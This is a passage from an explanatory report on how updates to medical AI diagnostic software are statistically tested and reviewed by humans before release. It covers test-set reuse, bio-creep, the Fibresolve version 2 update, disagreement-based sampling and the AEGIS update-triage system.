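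Suppose a team trains 20 candidates, all exactly as sensitive as the current model, and tests each on 250 diseased cases. Chance typically moves each result up or down by about two percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear about 3.7 points better than the current model on average, but this gain will vanish on new patients. Statisticians call this effect selection bias or the winner's curse. Real candidates tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

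In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured how often a better validation score is misleading. The study first applied a simple rule that accepts any update that scores better on validation data, the data used to choose among candidates. It then tested each accepted update on separate data that had played no part in the choice. An update that tied or did worse on the separate data counted as a false improvement.

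Across five datasets, most of them not medical, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements. When the validation gain was half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%, depending on the dataset. When the gain was above two points, it was 0% to 4%. A reviewer who sees a gain of 0.3 points on the data used to select the candidate therefore has little reason to believe the gain is real.

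BRIDGE is a procedure for deciding whether to accept an update. It begins with cross-fitting, in which the software divides the labelled cases into three parts, chooses the best candidate using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until it has used each part once for testing. The software then draws 20,000 random resamples of the combined results and calculates a bootstrap lower bound, which is the gain that 95% of the resamples exceed. BRIDGE accepts the update only if this lower bound is above a margin of half a point. This is stricter than a non-inferiority test, because the update has to show a gain.

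The medical evaluation used existing records for 12 tasks, including predicting deaths in intensive care and recognising cancerous calcifications from measurements of mammograms. Sunaryono repeated each task 200 times with different random divisions of the data, giving 2,400 decisions. He measured net benefit, counting one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. Under the simple rule, 20.0% of accepted updates were false improvements. BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates, and none was a false improvement.

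The result supports the principle more strongly than this particular method. All the false improvements under the simple rule came from two large American health surveys, and the difference across the six independent data sources was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). An ordinary holdout, with part of the data set aside only for judging, also reduced false improvements to zero, but it accepted fewer updates than BRIDGE (41 or 46 per 100 decisions, depending on the size of the holdout, compared with 50). Using the lower bound and the margin without cross-fitting also reduced false improvements to zero. Sunaryono tested changes to thresholds and combinations of models on tabular data, so the evidence does not extend to retrained models that read X-rays or CT scans.

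A hospital may not want an update even if it is a true improvement. For every 1,000 patients, the updates BRIDGE accepted found about 91 more true cases but raised 197 more false alarms, increasing the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386. This is a clear gain if finding one true case is worth raising four false alarms, though much of the gain probably came from moving a threshold that had never suited that weighting. A hospital that could not follow up 386 patients would judge the update differently, so reviewers need to know which measure the developer optimised and whether its weights match their own priorities.

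### Reusing a test set

A developer can use separate cases to choose a candidate model and to test it, and still make the test results unreliable by reusing the test set too often. After a candidate fails, the team changes something and tries again. The team learns a little about the test cases from each result, and after enough attempts it may find a model that performs well on those cases without being better for patients.

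Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated this process in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA. The simulated developer started with the best possible model, so any change could only make it worse, and tried 50 changes on one test set of 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each change passed or failed, and after a pass, pushed further in the same direction.

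Each test had a 10% error rate, but over the 50 attempts the procedure approved at least one worse model 75% of the time. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. The simulated developer was deliberately trying to exploit the test set, which few real teams would do, but a team can overfit to the test set unintentionally by keeping whatever scores well.

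The oldest remedy is to divide the permitted error rate among all the tests. This correction becomes severe when each result influences the next proposed update, because it has to cover every sequence of passes and failures that might have occurred. For 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% error rate equally among them allows each test about 0.0003%, a threshold so strict that very few real improvements would pass.

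Feng and colleagues found less wasteful methods that still hold the overall error at 10%. One passes an approved update's share of the permitted error on to later tests. Another accounts for the similarity between successive versions. The most successful requires the developer to specify in advance how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. The test then becomes more lenient the closer the real updates stay to that plan. In a simulation with 15 mostly beneficial updates and 800 test cases, this method approved an average of 5.5 updates, compared with two under the standard correction. The final AUC was 0.80 with this method and 0.75 with the standard correction.

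This fits well with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), since the maker already has to describe its retraining method in the modification protocol. Reporting only a pass or fail fits less well with release review, because reviewers want to see which patients the candidate missed. If they send those cases back to the developers, the next candidate may learn to get those patients right. A developer could keep two test sets, one for detailed examination and one that returns only a pass or fail, or replace part of the test set after every few updates.

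### Bio-creep and approval policies

Even a perfectly run test can approve a model that is slightly worse than the one in use, and these small losses can add up over successive updates. This is called bio-creep, a term from research on drug trials in which each new drug only has to be no more than a set margin worse than the last one.

In the following invented series, each version of a diagnostic model is two percentage points less sensitive than the one before. The developer tests every version on 1,000 diseased cases with a five-point margin. Consecutive versions disagree on 10% of cases, and disagreement with the original grows by two points with each version. The limits are one-sided 95% limits on the loss of sensitivity.

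| Version | Sensitivity | Largest plausible loss against the previous version | Result | Largest plausible loss against the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 88% | 3.6 points | Pass | 3.6 points | Pass |
| 2 | 86% | 3.6 points | Pass | 5.8 points | Fail |
| 3 | 84% | 3.6 points | Pass | 7.9 points | Fail |
| 4 | 82% | 3.6 points | Pass | 10.0 points | Fail |
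| 5 | 80% | 3.6 points | Pass | 12.1 points | Fail |

After five updates that each passed a comparison with the previous version, the software misses 200 of the 1,000 patients instead of 100. Comparing each update with the original would have stopped the series at version 2.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several policies for approving updates automatically. An update was acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than five points worse and at least one was better. In one simulation, each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other. The measure that declined alternated, so the model slowly became worse on both. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered.

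| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, improvement then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the latest approved version only | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing against only the latest version failed in the first simulation, where the model lost about seven points after roughly nine approved updates. Testing against only the original failed in the second simulation. Once the model had improved from 70% to 80%, a version at 75% was worse than the one in use but still easily better than the original, so it was approved.

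The FDA recommends comparing a candidate with both the original and the latest version, which would have prevented both of these failures. But if a model improves from 80% to 90% and then loses two points with each update, every version can pass both comparisons as the model falls back to 80%. The policy in the last row of the table prevents this by comparing the candidate with every previously approved version. A developer could get most of this protection by including the best earlier version in the comparison.

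The last policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. To do this, it gives the developer an allowance of permitted error. Each new test uses part of the allowance, and that part is restored when the test leaves the window. A variant increases the allowance whenever a version proves clearly superior.

This protection delays good updates, so patients wait longer for a better model when a developer's updates are nearly always good. In a simulation where every proposal was four points better than the version in use, all the approval policies ended at a sensitivity of about 80%. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the strict policy, 77.1% when testing against only the latest version, and 79.0% when approving everything.

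These guarantees depend on patients and equipment staying much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models change over time, so that a worse model sometimes looked better, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of about 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the original model. This limitation is serious because drift is a common reason for retraining.

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) tried to handle changing conditions by having software learn how cautiously to approve updates. The method draws on many approval strategies, from quick to very cautious, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. The model may abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty, which in a hospital would mean leaving the case to a doctor. As long as conditions do not change too abruptly, the average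 error stays close to or below the penalty for abstaining. The method needs a new batch of cases with confirmed diagnoses at every step, so it would be hard to use for a disease that takes months to confirm.

For long-running software, the 2019 study suggested that experts carry out a thorough analysis every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between. In *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software”*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) agreed with their critics that the policies need substantial further work before anyone can know whether they are safe in practice. A developer can apply the simplest lesson without waiting for that work, by keeping the original and every released version and running them all on each new test set.

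### The second version of Fibresolve

The update to Fibresolve, the cloud tool for recognising idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), is one of the few published cases of a company testing an update under an FDA-authorised PCCP. The FDA authorised the plan together with version 1, and the developer then made one planned change, adding the component that takes in age, sex and lung capacity.

The plan set three statistical requirements. The developer had to show that version 2 met the original device's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and that it was non-inferior to version 1 with a margin of ten percentage points. The developer also had to compare the versions in subgroups.

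Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported version 1's authorisation. The patients came from two American hospitals, and 83 had IPF. Their diagnoses were unusually reliable because groups of specialists had agreed on them and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
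|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, and would also have passed with a two-point margin, because the intervals exclude a sensitivity loss of more than 1.2 points and a specificity loss of more than 0.5 points. This is good evidence that the update did not make the model much worse for these patients.

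The evidence that it helped is weaker. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the counts in the table imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The paper gives a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, but that figure fits a comparison of how many patients each version flagged (63 for both), so it is not evidence that they were equally accurate.

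The gain was even smaller on the thin-slice CT scans the product is intended for. Among 40 IPF patients with these scans, version 2 recognised 23 and version 1 recognised 22. In patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions had a sensitivity of only 11.8%, so the new inputs did not improve recognition of early disease, which is the hardest to recognise.

Lung capacity was missing for 29 of the 300 patients. Version 2 uses version 1 for these patients, so their results could not differ. Among the 75 IPF patients whom the new component assessed, version 1 detected 29 and version 2 detected 32. Sending incomplete cases to the old model is a sensible design, but it makes the measured effect depend partly on how often hospitals record lung capacity.

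#### What the ten-point margin permits

A ten-point margin on its own would allow sensitivity to fall from 41% to almost 31%. The software would then detect about 26 of the 83 patients instead of 34, nearly a quarter fewer.

According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, the plan based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. In this group of patients, that was 31.0%, ten points below the estimate. Presumably the reasoning was that version 1's true sensitivity might have been as low as 31% when the FDA authorised it, so a new version with that sensitivity would be no worse than what the agency had already accepted.

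This justification is weak for a paired test. The interval is wide because only 83 patients had IPF. Both versions were tested on the same 83, so uncertainty about how hard those patients were to diagnose largely cancels out when the versions are compared. Basing the margin on the interval also means that a smaller original study would have led to a wider interval and an even looser margin. The explanation doesn't fit specificity either, where the lower end of the interval was only about five points below version 1's estimate but the margin was still ten.

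The number of available patients may be the more practical explanation. If the two models disagree on 10% of cases, 83 diseased cases are enough for a margin of about 8.6 points, but a five-point margin would need 247. IPF is hard to confirm, and diagnosis took a median of 213 days in this group. A company that had to find another 164 patients, most of them with surgical tissue, might never update its software.

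The other targets provided more protection than the margin did. To show at the 5% level that sensitivity was above 30%, a version had to recognise at least 33 of the 83 IPF patients, only one fewer than version 1 had recognised. But this protection depended on the small sample. With 1,000 patients, a version could have met the same target with a sensitivity of about 32%, and the margin would have been just as lenient. If the company tests an update on a larger group, it would do better to set a smaller margin on medical grounds.

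#### What reusing the patients permits

Reusing the same 300 patients allowed a paired comparison on some of the best-confirmed diagnoses available, and it was much faster than a new clinical study. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that commissioning a new study for each revision would make patients wait longer for improvements. They also acknowledge that their analysis is not a new, independent validation.

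The developer could still learn from version 1's results on these patients, even though they were kept out of training. Its staff knew those results, overall and by subgroup, when they evaluated version 2, and could have known them when they designed the new component. Any resulting bias is probably small, because there was a single planned change and one published comparison. Trying several versions of the new component on the 300 patients and reporting the best would be a greater concern, and the paper does not give the number of attempts.

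The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the group includes no scans from newer machines, and 85.7% of the patients were white. If the company tests a third and fourth version on the same 300 patients, these gaps will remain, and its staff will learn more about them each time. Adding recent patients at every update, even 50 at a time, would gradually correct both problems. Running version 1 on the new patients too would preserve the comparison with the model the FDA examined.

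## What human reviewers examine and how they decide

A candidate model that passes its statistical tests still needs human approval, because the results don't show whether the developer followed its own plan or whether a gain in sensitivity justifies the extra false alarms. Regulators mostly let companies choose the reviewers and decide what evidence those reviewers see.

### Roles and documents

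The maker of the hypothetical brain-bleed software could run its release review with four people.

| Role | Job in the review |
|---|---|
| Developer | Explains what changed and why, and answers questions |
| Clinician | Reads scans and judges how much harm the candidate's errors could do |
| Statistician | Compares the results with the test plan and asks how many candidates the team tried |
| Quality officer | Checks that the change fits the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and that the tested version is the one going onto the server |

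The developer should not have a vote but has to attend, because nobody else knows the candidate model well enough to explain an odd result. The other three should come from outside the team that built the model. A small company may have to hire the clinician and the statistician.

The clinician and the developer also need to understand each other. In *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs*, Gondara, Arbour and colleagues (2025) describe four years of building language models for the British Columbia Cancer Registry in Canada. The registry's experts and developers decided together that one model should raise as few false alarms as possible while missing fewer than 2% of the tumours the registry must record. Gondara and colleagues warn that such experts may feel they know too little about AI to take part. In a release review, it would help to give clinicians the results as numbers of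 patients, such as "four more missed bleeds in every 100", and have the statistician assess the AUC.

The reviewers should receive the documents a few days before they meet.

| Document | What reviewers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Description of the change | Whether the developer altered anything else |
| Record of the training data | Where the cases came from, and who diagnosed them |
| Test plan, dated before the test | Whether anyone moved a margin or a threshold afterwards |
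| Results for every candidate tested, including failures | Whether the team picked a lucky winner |
| Disagreement cases, with the scans | Which patients gain and which lose |
| Risk analysis and draft notice to hospitals | Whether users will know what to do differently |

For AEGIS, the update-sorting system described earlier, Afdideh and colleagues require a useful set of records for each decision: the measured values, the thresholds in force, the drift statistics, the reasons for the outcome and a hash of each dataset. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. A hash of the model would let the quality officer confirm that the version on the server is the one the reviewers approved.

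The test plan also needs a rule for cases on which the experts disagree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an evaluation of AI that answers questions about patients with a blood cancer, the experts agreed directly on 326 of 500 answers (65%). Adjudication settled another 143, and the researchers excluded the remaining 31. If reviewers settle such disputes after learning which diagnosis favours the candidate, they can unintentionally bias the result. Excluding disputed cases is safer, but it removes some of the hardest patients from the test, so the report should give the number excluded.

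Reviewers' connections to the developer may also matter. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), three doctors rated answers from two versions of a system that answers questions about hospital records, without knowing which version had produced each answer. The main analysis left out the doctor who was an author and counted an answer as correct only if both of the others accepted it. Correct answers rose from 12 of 50 with one version to 23 of 50 with the other. But the ratings from the only doctor with no earlier connection to the author showed a gain of one answer in 50.

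This doesn't prove the connection biased anyone. The unconnected doctor was also the least experienced and the most lenient, accepting 65 of the 100 answers, while the two senior doctors accepted between 39 and 46. With so few pairs, a real gain of up to about 22 points could have failed to show up in that doctor's ratings. A company should still record its reviewers' connections, and a single clinician's opinion is weak evidence for a release.

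At the end of the meeting, the reviewers approve the candidate, return it or reject it, and write down why. Their reasons should be specific enough for the developers to know what to do next and for an outsider to judge whether the decision was sensible. For example, the record might read, "Returned. The candidate met both margins, but it missed four bleeds that the current model flags, three of them in patients who had had brain surgery. Retest on at least 100 such patients." A record that said only "Approved after discussion" would be useless to anyone investigating a missed bleed a year later. The record should also include any reviewer's dissent.

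### Choosing which cases to read

Suppose the company has 10,000 recent scans, 100 of which show a bleed, and the two models give different answers on 300. Its clinicians have time to read 200 scans.

| How they choose | What the 200 scans contain | What reviewers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About two bleeds and six disagreement cases | How often the candidate is wrong on ordinary patients | Nearly everything about missed bleeds |
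| By risk | The dangerous or difficult cases they ask for | Whether the candidate fails where failure does most harm | The error rate among all patients |
| By disagreement | 200 of the 300 disagreement cases | Which model is better | Errors that both models make |

A random sample is the fairest, but reviewers can easily draw too strong a conclusion from a small one. If they check 60 random cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 5%. At a 5% error rate, each case has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance of 60 correct cases in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. That is just low enough to rule out a 5% error rate at the usual 95% confidence level, but a 4% rate remains possible. For a service that analyses 100,000 scans a year, a 4% rate would mean 4,000 wrong answers.

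When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. Ruling out an error rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 correct cases in a row, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error in 60 cases raises the upper limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

Sensitivity is even harder to check this way. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a random sample of 60 scans has a 55% chance of containing no bleeds. The reviewers could therefore find no errors even if the candidate misses every bleed.

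Choosing cases by risk solves that problem. Gondara and colleagues suggest selecting cases where the model is uncertain or a correct answer is especially important. Clinical importance is the better guide for a release review, because a retrained model can be confident and wrong. The brain-bleed reviewers might ask for scans that show very small bleeds, scans of patients who have had brain surgery, and scans from the new machines. They can't use the results to estimate an overall error rate, because they chose difficult cases.

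### Why only disagreement cases can change relative accuracy

As in the paired comparison described earlier, cases where the models agree count equally for both, so only the 300 cases where they disagree can make one model more accurate than the other.

If the candidate is right about all 300, its accuracy is three percentage points higher than the current model's, and if it is wrong about all 300, three points lower. The company knows this three-point limit before anyone diagnoses the scans. If the candidate is right about 180 and wrong about 120, the gain is (180 − 120) / 10,000, or 0.6 points.

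Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a testing procedure called DISCERN on this fact. It has three steps:

1. Run both models on incoming cases and count the disagreements. If the disagreement rate is reliably below the largest tolerable loss of accuracy, certify the update without any diagnoses.
2. Otherwise, have experts diagnose a random sample of the disagreement cases.
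3. Recalculate the plausible range for the loss after each diagnosis. Stop once the whole range is below the tolerable loss, which makes the update acceptable, or above zero, which makes it a step backwards.

An ordinary statistical test becomes unreliable if people check the results every day and stop when they like them. DISCERN avoids this by using wider ranges, calculated so that there is at least a 95% chance that every range contains the true value. Reviewers can then stop whenever they have seen enough.

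Reviewers may sample some kinds of disagreement more heavily than others, as long as they weight the results. Suppose the two models disagree on 300 scans. Only the current model reports a bleed in 60 of them, and only the candidate does in the other 240. The reviewers read all 60, because each could be a bleed that the update would miss. They also read a random quarter of the 240 and count each of those four times.

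| | Scans read | Real bleeds found | Estimated bleeds in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current model reports a bleed (60) | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the candidate reports a bleed (240) | 60 | 3 | 12 |

By the best estimate, the candidate model finds 12 bleeds that the current model misses and misses four that the current model finds, a net gain of eight. It also adds 228 false alarms and removes 56, so its overall accuracy is 1.6 points lower. The estimate of 12 is based on only three confirmed bleeds, so the true number could be from about four to 30. The reviewers would do well to read the remaining 180 scans before claiming that the update helps.

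Teams must choose cases for expert review before learning the diagnoses. Balachandran gives the example of a team that sends a case to its experts because a user complained about the result. Cases that have already gone wrong then enter the sample too often, and the sampling weights no longer correct for it. Another AI model can choose the cases, even if it chooses badly, as long as every disagreement keeps a known minimum chance of selection.

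#### How many diagnoses DISCERN saves

Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 streams of data through 785 pairs of old and new models. When the tolerable loss was one percentage point, 56% of the harmless updates needed no expert labels. In the 163 tests of harmless updates with disagreement rates above roughly 1%, the procedure needed a median of 327 labels. Labelling every case, whether or not the models agreed, took a median of 2,906. In the main set of tests, the procedure raised no false alarms and detected 651 of the 660 updates that lost at least two percentage points of accuracy.

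None of the data was medical. The models sorted documents, short texts and ordinary photographs whose labels were already available. A hospital may have no reliable diagnosis for many of its disagreement cases. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* studied AI that looks for broken ribs on chest X-rays. The researchers wanted to check fractures that the software had flagged but the radiologists' reports had not mentioned. Many of these patients had never had a CT scan that could confirm or rule out a fracture, and the team reviewed 11 selected cases. Doctors may order a CT scan because they already suspect a fracture, so cases with a scan can't be assumed to represent the rest.

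Overall accuracy is also a poor measure for a rare disease. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions, fewer than 1% of the mammography examinations were of women with cancer. A candidate that missed all of those cancers but otherwise matched the current model would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, and DISCERN could certify it without using any diagnoses. The method can count a missed cancer as, for example, 100 ordinary errors, but experts would then have to review cases if the models disagreed on more than 0.01% of them. The label-free step would therefore help far less with diagnostic software than these results suggest.

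The procedure can also produce a separate verdict for each patient group that the developer names in advance. In 72 tests with planted harm, it identified 89% of the affected groups. Its ranges can become unreliable if conditions change during a test, but restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases corrected most of this problem.

#### Errors that both models share

If both models miss the same 20 bleeds, those patients never appear among the disagreement cases. DISCERN can show that the candidate is no worse than the current model even if neither is good enough.

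Clinical studies sometimes also miss errors that software and doctors share. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the software and the radiologist's report agreed, the study took their answer as the truth, and experts re-examined only the disagreements. A scan with a clot that both had missed therefore counted as healthy, which made both look more sensitive than they were. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study in Wales, also took agreement between software and pathologists as the truth. Two versions of one model probably share more errors than a model and a doctor do, because the versions learned from many of the same cases.

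The company can estimate the candidate's own accuracy from the current model's known performance by labeling only the cases where the two models disagree, as Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) do in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*. This requires fewer labels, but it assumes that the old results still hold for the new patients, which may not be true after drift.

Reading random cases on which the models agree is a slow way to find bleeds that both miss. If both models miss 20 bleeds among roughly 10,000 scans, reviewers would need to read about 1,500 scans to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. A reference test set with many confirmed bleeds will expose shared misses much sooner. Reviewers therefore need the reference test set to find out how good the candidate is and the disagreement cases to see what it would change.

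### Expert audits designed like clinical trials

The British Columbia Cancer Registry found that a reference test set can be misleading. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes an audit of a model that classifies pathology reports by whether they describe tumours the registry must record. The audit design would also suit diagnostic software, although this model does not diagnose patients.

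In the audit, experts and the model classify the same random sample of reports, and the experts do not see any software's classifications. This blinding matters because people who see software's answer first tend to trust it. In the Welsh biopsy study, by contrast, the second review of discrepancies was unblinded.

The registry chose a margin of two percentage points and assumed that its experts were right 98% of the time. With those values, the trial formula required 1,506 reports. Reviewing them at one minute each takes about 25 hours of expert work, which the registry now spreads over 12 monthly batches.

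The first model classified 98% of reportable tumours correctly on held-out test data, but 85% in the audit of the live system. For reports that the registry did not need to record, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. The developers had deliberately collected many unusual non-reportable tumours for training and took the test cases from the same collection, so the test set had the same unrealistic mix. They had also tuned the model's cut-offs to part of that collection, and the cut-offs did not work on ordinary reports.

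The team trained a simpler replacement on 40,000 randomly chosen reports, and it passed a second audit. This is a single case, but the 13-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. It is a good reason to test every candidate on some fresh, randomly chosen patients, however well it does on the reference test set.

The monthly parts give early warning only of large failures. Each contains about 125 reports, of which perhaps 88 describe reportable tumours. The first model would have missed about 13 of those instead of the expected two, an obvious difference. A fall from 98% to 96% would add only about two misses a month, too few to distinguish from chance.

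The audit has two weaknesses that a release review should avoid. First, it treated the experts' answers as correct, although the registry expected about 2% of them to be wrong. Even a perfect model would therefore disagree with the experts on about 2% of reports, which is the whole margin. Having a second expert settle the disagreements would largely solve this. Second, the sample came only from reports that older, rule-based software had already flagged, so the audit could not reveal tumours that software had missed.

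Gondara and colleagues later recommended a small expert audit before a model goes into use and regular audits afterward, for example every six months. The first audit can catch obvious faults, but it has the same limits as any sample of 60 cases.

### AEGIS and the updates that people never see

A company that retrains its model every month may not want to convene four people each time. AEGIS is meant for this situation and uses software to identify which candidates need human attention. The software checks the following rules in order and stops at the first that applies. The thresholds are illustrative values from the sepsis demonstration.

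| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitivity below 65% | Reject |
| 2 | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the first approved version's | Clinical review |
| 3 | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70, or concerns about fairness or explainability | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| 4 | None of these | Approve |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use has a sensitivity on the newest patients below 65% or well below its earlier result, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. The system can therefore approve a candidate and sound this alarm in the same round. Rejection together with an alarm is the worst combination, because the current model has a problem and there is nothing to replace it with.

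The demonstration used the records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one American hospital and some from a second hospital. Afdideh and colleagues set aside 4,067 patients as a fixed test set and designed the later rounds to trigger each kind of decision.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting data | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0 | Approve |
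| 1–5 | Same hospital | 74.2–75.3% | 92.6–93.2% | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from the second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean data, with the second hospital's patients still in the training set | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 69.7% | 95.6% | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean data | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.03 | Approve |
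| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

In a simulation, the software sent one candidate in 11 to clinicians. The simulation tested only this sorting, so it provides no evidence about what clinicians would have decided or how long they would have taken.

#### Candidates the rules let through

Round 9 shows how much the choice of rules matters. The system approved the candidate without human review, even though its specificity was 85.6%, compared with 93.3% for the first version. If sepsis affected 88 in every 1,000 patients, as in the first training set, the candidate would find nine more cases per 1,000 patients than the first version but raise 70 more false alarms, more than doubling their number. The AUC was almost unchanged (0.919 compared with 0.922), so the candidate was mainly flagging more patients and was no better at distinguishing those with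 sepsis from those without it.

Clinicians never judged that trade-off because only sensitivity is compared with the first version. Specificity triggers a review only if it falls below 60%, so false alarms could rise from 61 to 365 per 1,000 patients before the rules required a review. Applying the same 1.5-point tolerance to specificity would have sent rounds 6 and 9 to clinicians, but not rounds 1 to 5.

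The approval in round 8 is harder to defend. The candidate's sensitivity was 2.6 points below the first version's, a larger loss than the 2.1 points that led to a review in round 7, so under the published rules it should also have gone to clinicians. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the approval to a "gold-standard deferral", which apparently sets the comparison aside when the alarm goes off. They argue that problems with the current model make releasing a replacement more urgent. That may be true, but lower sensitivity in an emergency replacement seems a strong reason to have a clinician review it.

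The rules leave two other gaps, although neither affected the run. The system compares sensitivity only with the first version, so after round 9 it could approve a candidate with a sensitivity of 71%, a loss of 11 points from the version just approved. Drift scores between 0.70 and 0.90 trigger neither closer monitoring nor the alarm. Afdideh and colleagues left this gap to stop the system from switching back and forth, but it means a candidate can receive less scrutiny when the patients have changed more.

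Afdideh and colleagues also redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times and counted how often each decision stayed the same. The approvals in rounds 8 and 9 held in at least 93% of the redraws, and the decision to review in round 7 held in only 59%. A high figure means the decision depended little on which patients were drawn, but it doesn't show that the rules are sound. A low figure is more useful because a company could send any candidate with one to its reviewers.

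A clinician might also have noticed a fault that affected every version. One of the model's most influential inputs was the patient's total length of stay in intensive care, which is not yet known when an early warning would be useful. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated the inputs over each patient's whole stay and that the model is unfit for clinical use. But the fault triggered none of the system's rules, and eight of the 11 versions received full approval.

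Reviewers who reject a candidate should also decide what happens to its data. In the sepsis run, new records stayed in the training set whether or not reviewers approved the candidate. After round 10, corrupted records made up more than half of that set, so the next candidate would have learned from them too.

In a second demonstration, with software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, Afdideh and colleagues switched off clinical review and conditional approval because they considered intermediate outcomes too risky for planning surgery or radiotherapy. The system could then only approve or reject, and it rejected five candidates in a row. Their scores for overlap with experts' outlines had fallen from 0.742 to between 0.698 and 0.723. With a tolerance of 0.019, the system would have approved all five, because each approval would have lowered the standard for the next, an effect known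 as bio-creep. With the same tolerance but the standard held at 0.742, only the first would have passed.

#### The drift score and the size of the batch

AEGIS calculates its drift score from 34 measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure. A statistical test compares each measurement in new patients with the same measurement in earlier ones, and the score is the share that differ significantly. A score of 0.30 therefore means that about ten of the 34 differ significantly.

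Afdideh and colleagues tested whether the score detects real differences by drawing 100 batches of patients from each of the two hospitals at several batch sizes. The table shows how often batches from the second hospital reached the 0.30 threshold.

| Patients in the batch | Average score, second hospital | Batches that reached 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
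| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% |

No batch from the original hospital reached the threshold, so there were no false alarms. But batches from the second hospital reached it reliably only when they had about 500 patients. The score rose with batch size even though the second hospital's patients were equally different at every size, because a larger batch makes the same difference easier to detect. The score therefore reflects the amount of data as well as drift.

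Even in smaller batches of 100 patients, every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, so a lower threshold would have separated them perfectly. A company could set the threshold according to batch size, or combine several small batches before testing them.

Even then, the score covers only the model's inputs, each one separately, so it cannot detect concept drift or a change in how two measurements vary together. A hospital that sends 100 patients a month would also need five months to fill a batch of 500. Its doctors might notice a new kind of patient in the first week, so a company that uses such a system should let them request a clinical review.

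## Evidence on whether human review catches harmful updates

To measure how well release review works, researchers would have to count the harmful updates that reviewers stopped and the ones they approved. A PubMed search found no study of medical AI that did this, although one may exist elsewhere. The case for human review therefore depends on indirect evidence, most of it about people doing similar tasks.

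The gap exists partly because researchers have had few updates to study. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 paper, describes real-world updates to clinical prediction models as mostly one-off, and Wu and colleagues found retraining reported for only six of 416 authorised devices. Companies also have little reason to publish details of updates they rejected.

A direct test of whether human review catches harmful updates would not be hard to design. Researchers could prepare 40 candidate models, plant a known fault in 20, and give each model's documents to review teams who don't know which are faulty. The researchers would have to count both the faulty models and the sound ones that the teams rejected, because a team that rejected everything would catch every fault.

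### Versions that testers stopped in Moscow

In the clearest documented case of people holding back a version of diagnostic software, Moscow's testers sent version 0.14.0 of the Celsus mammography software back to its developer, mainly because its AUC was below a fixed pass mark. A radiologist also found two display faults by looking at the software's output for just four women. But 0.14.0 was the first version the testers saw, so they stopped a new product rather than an update to one in use.

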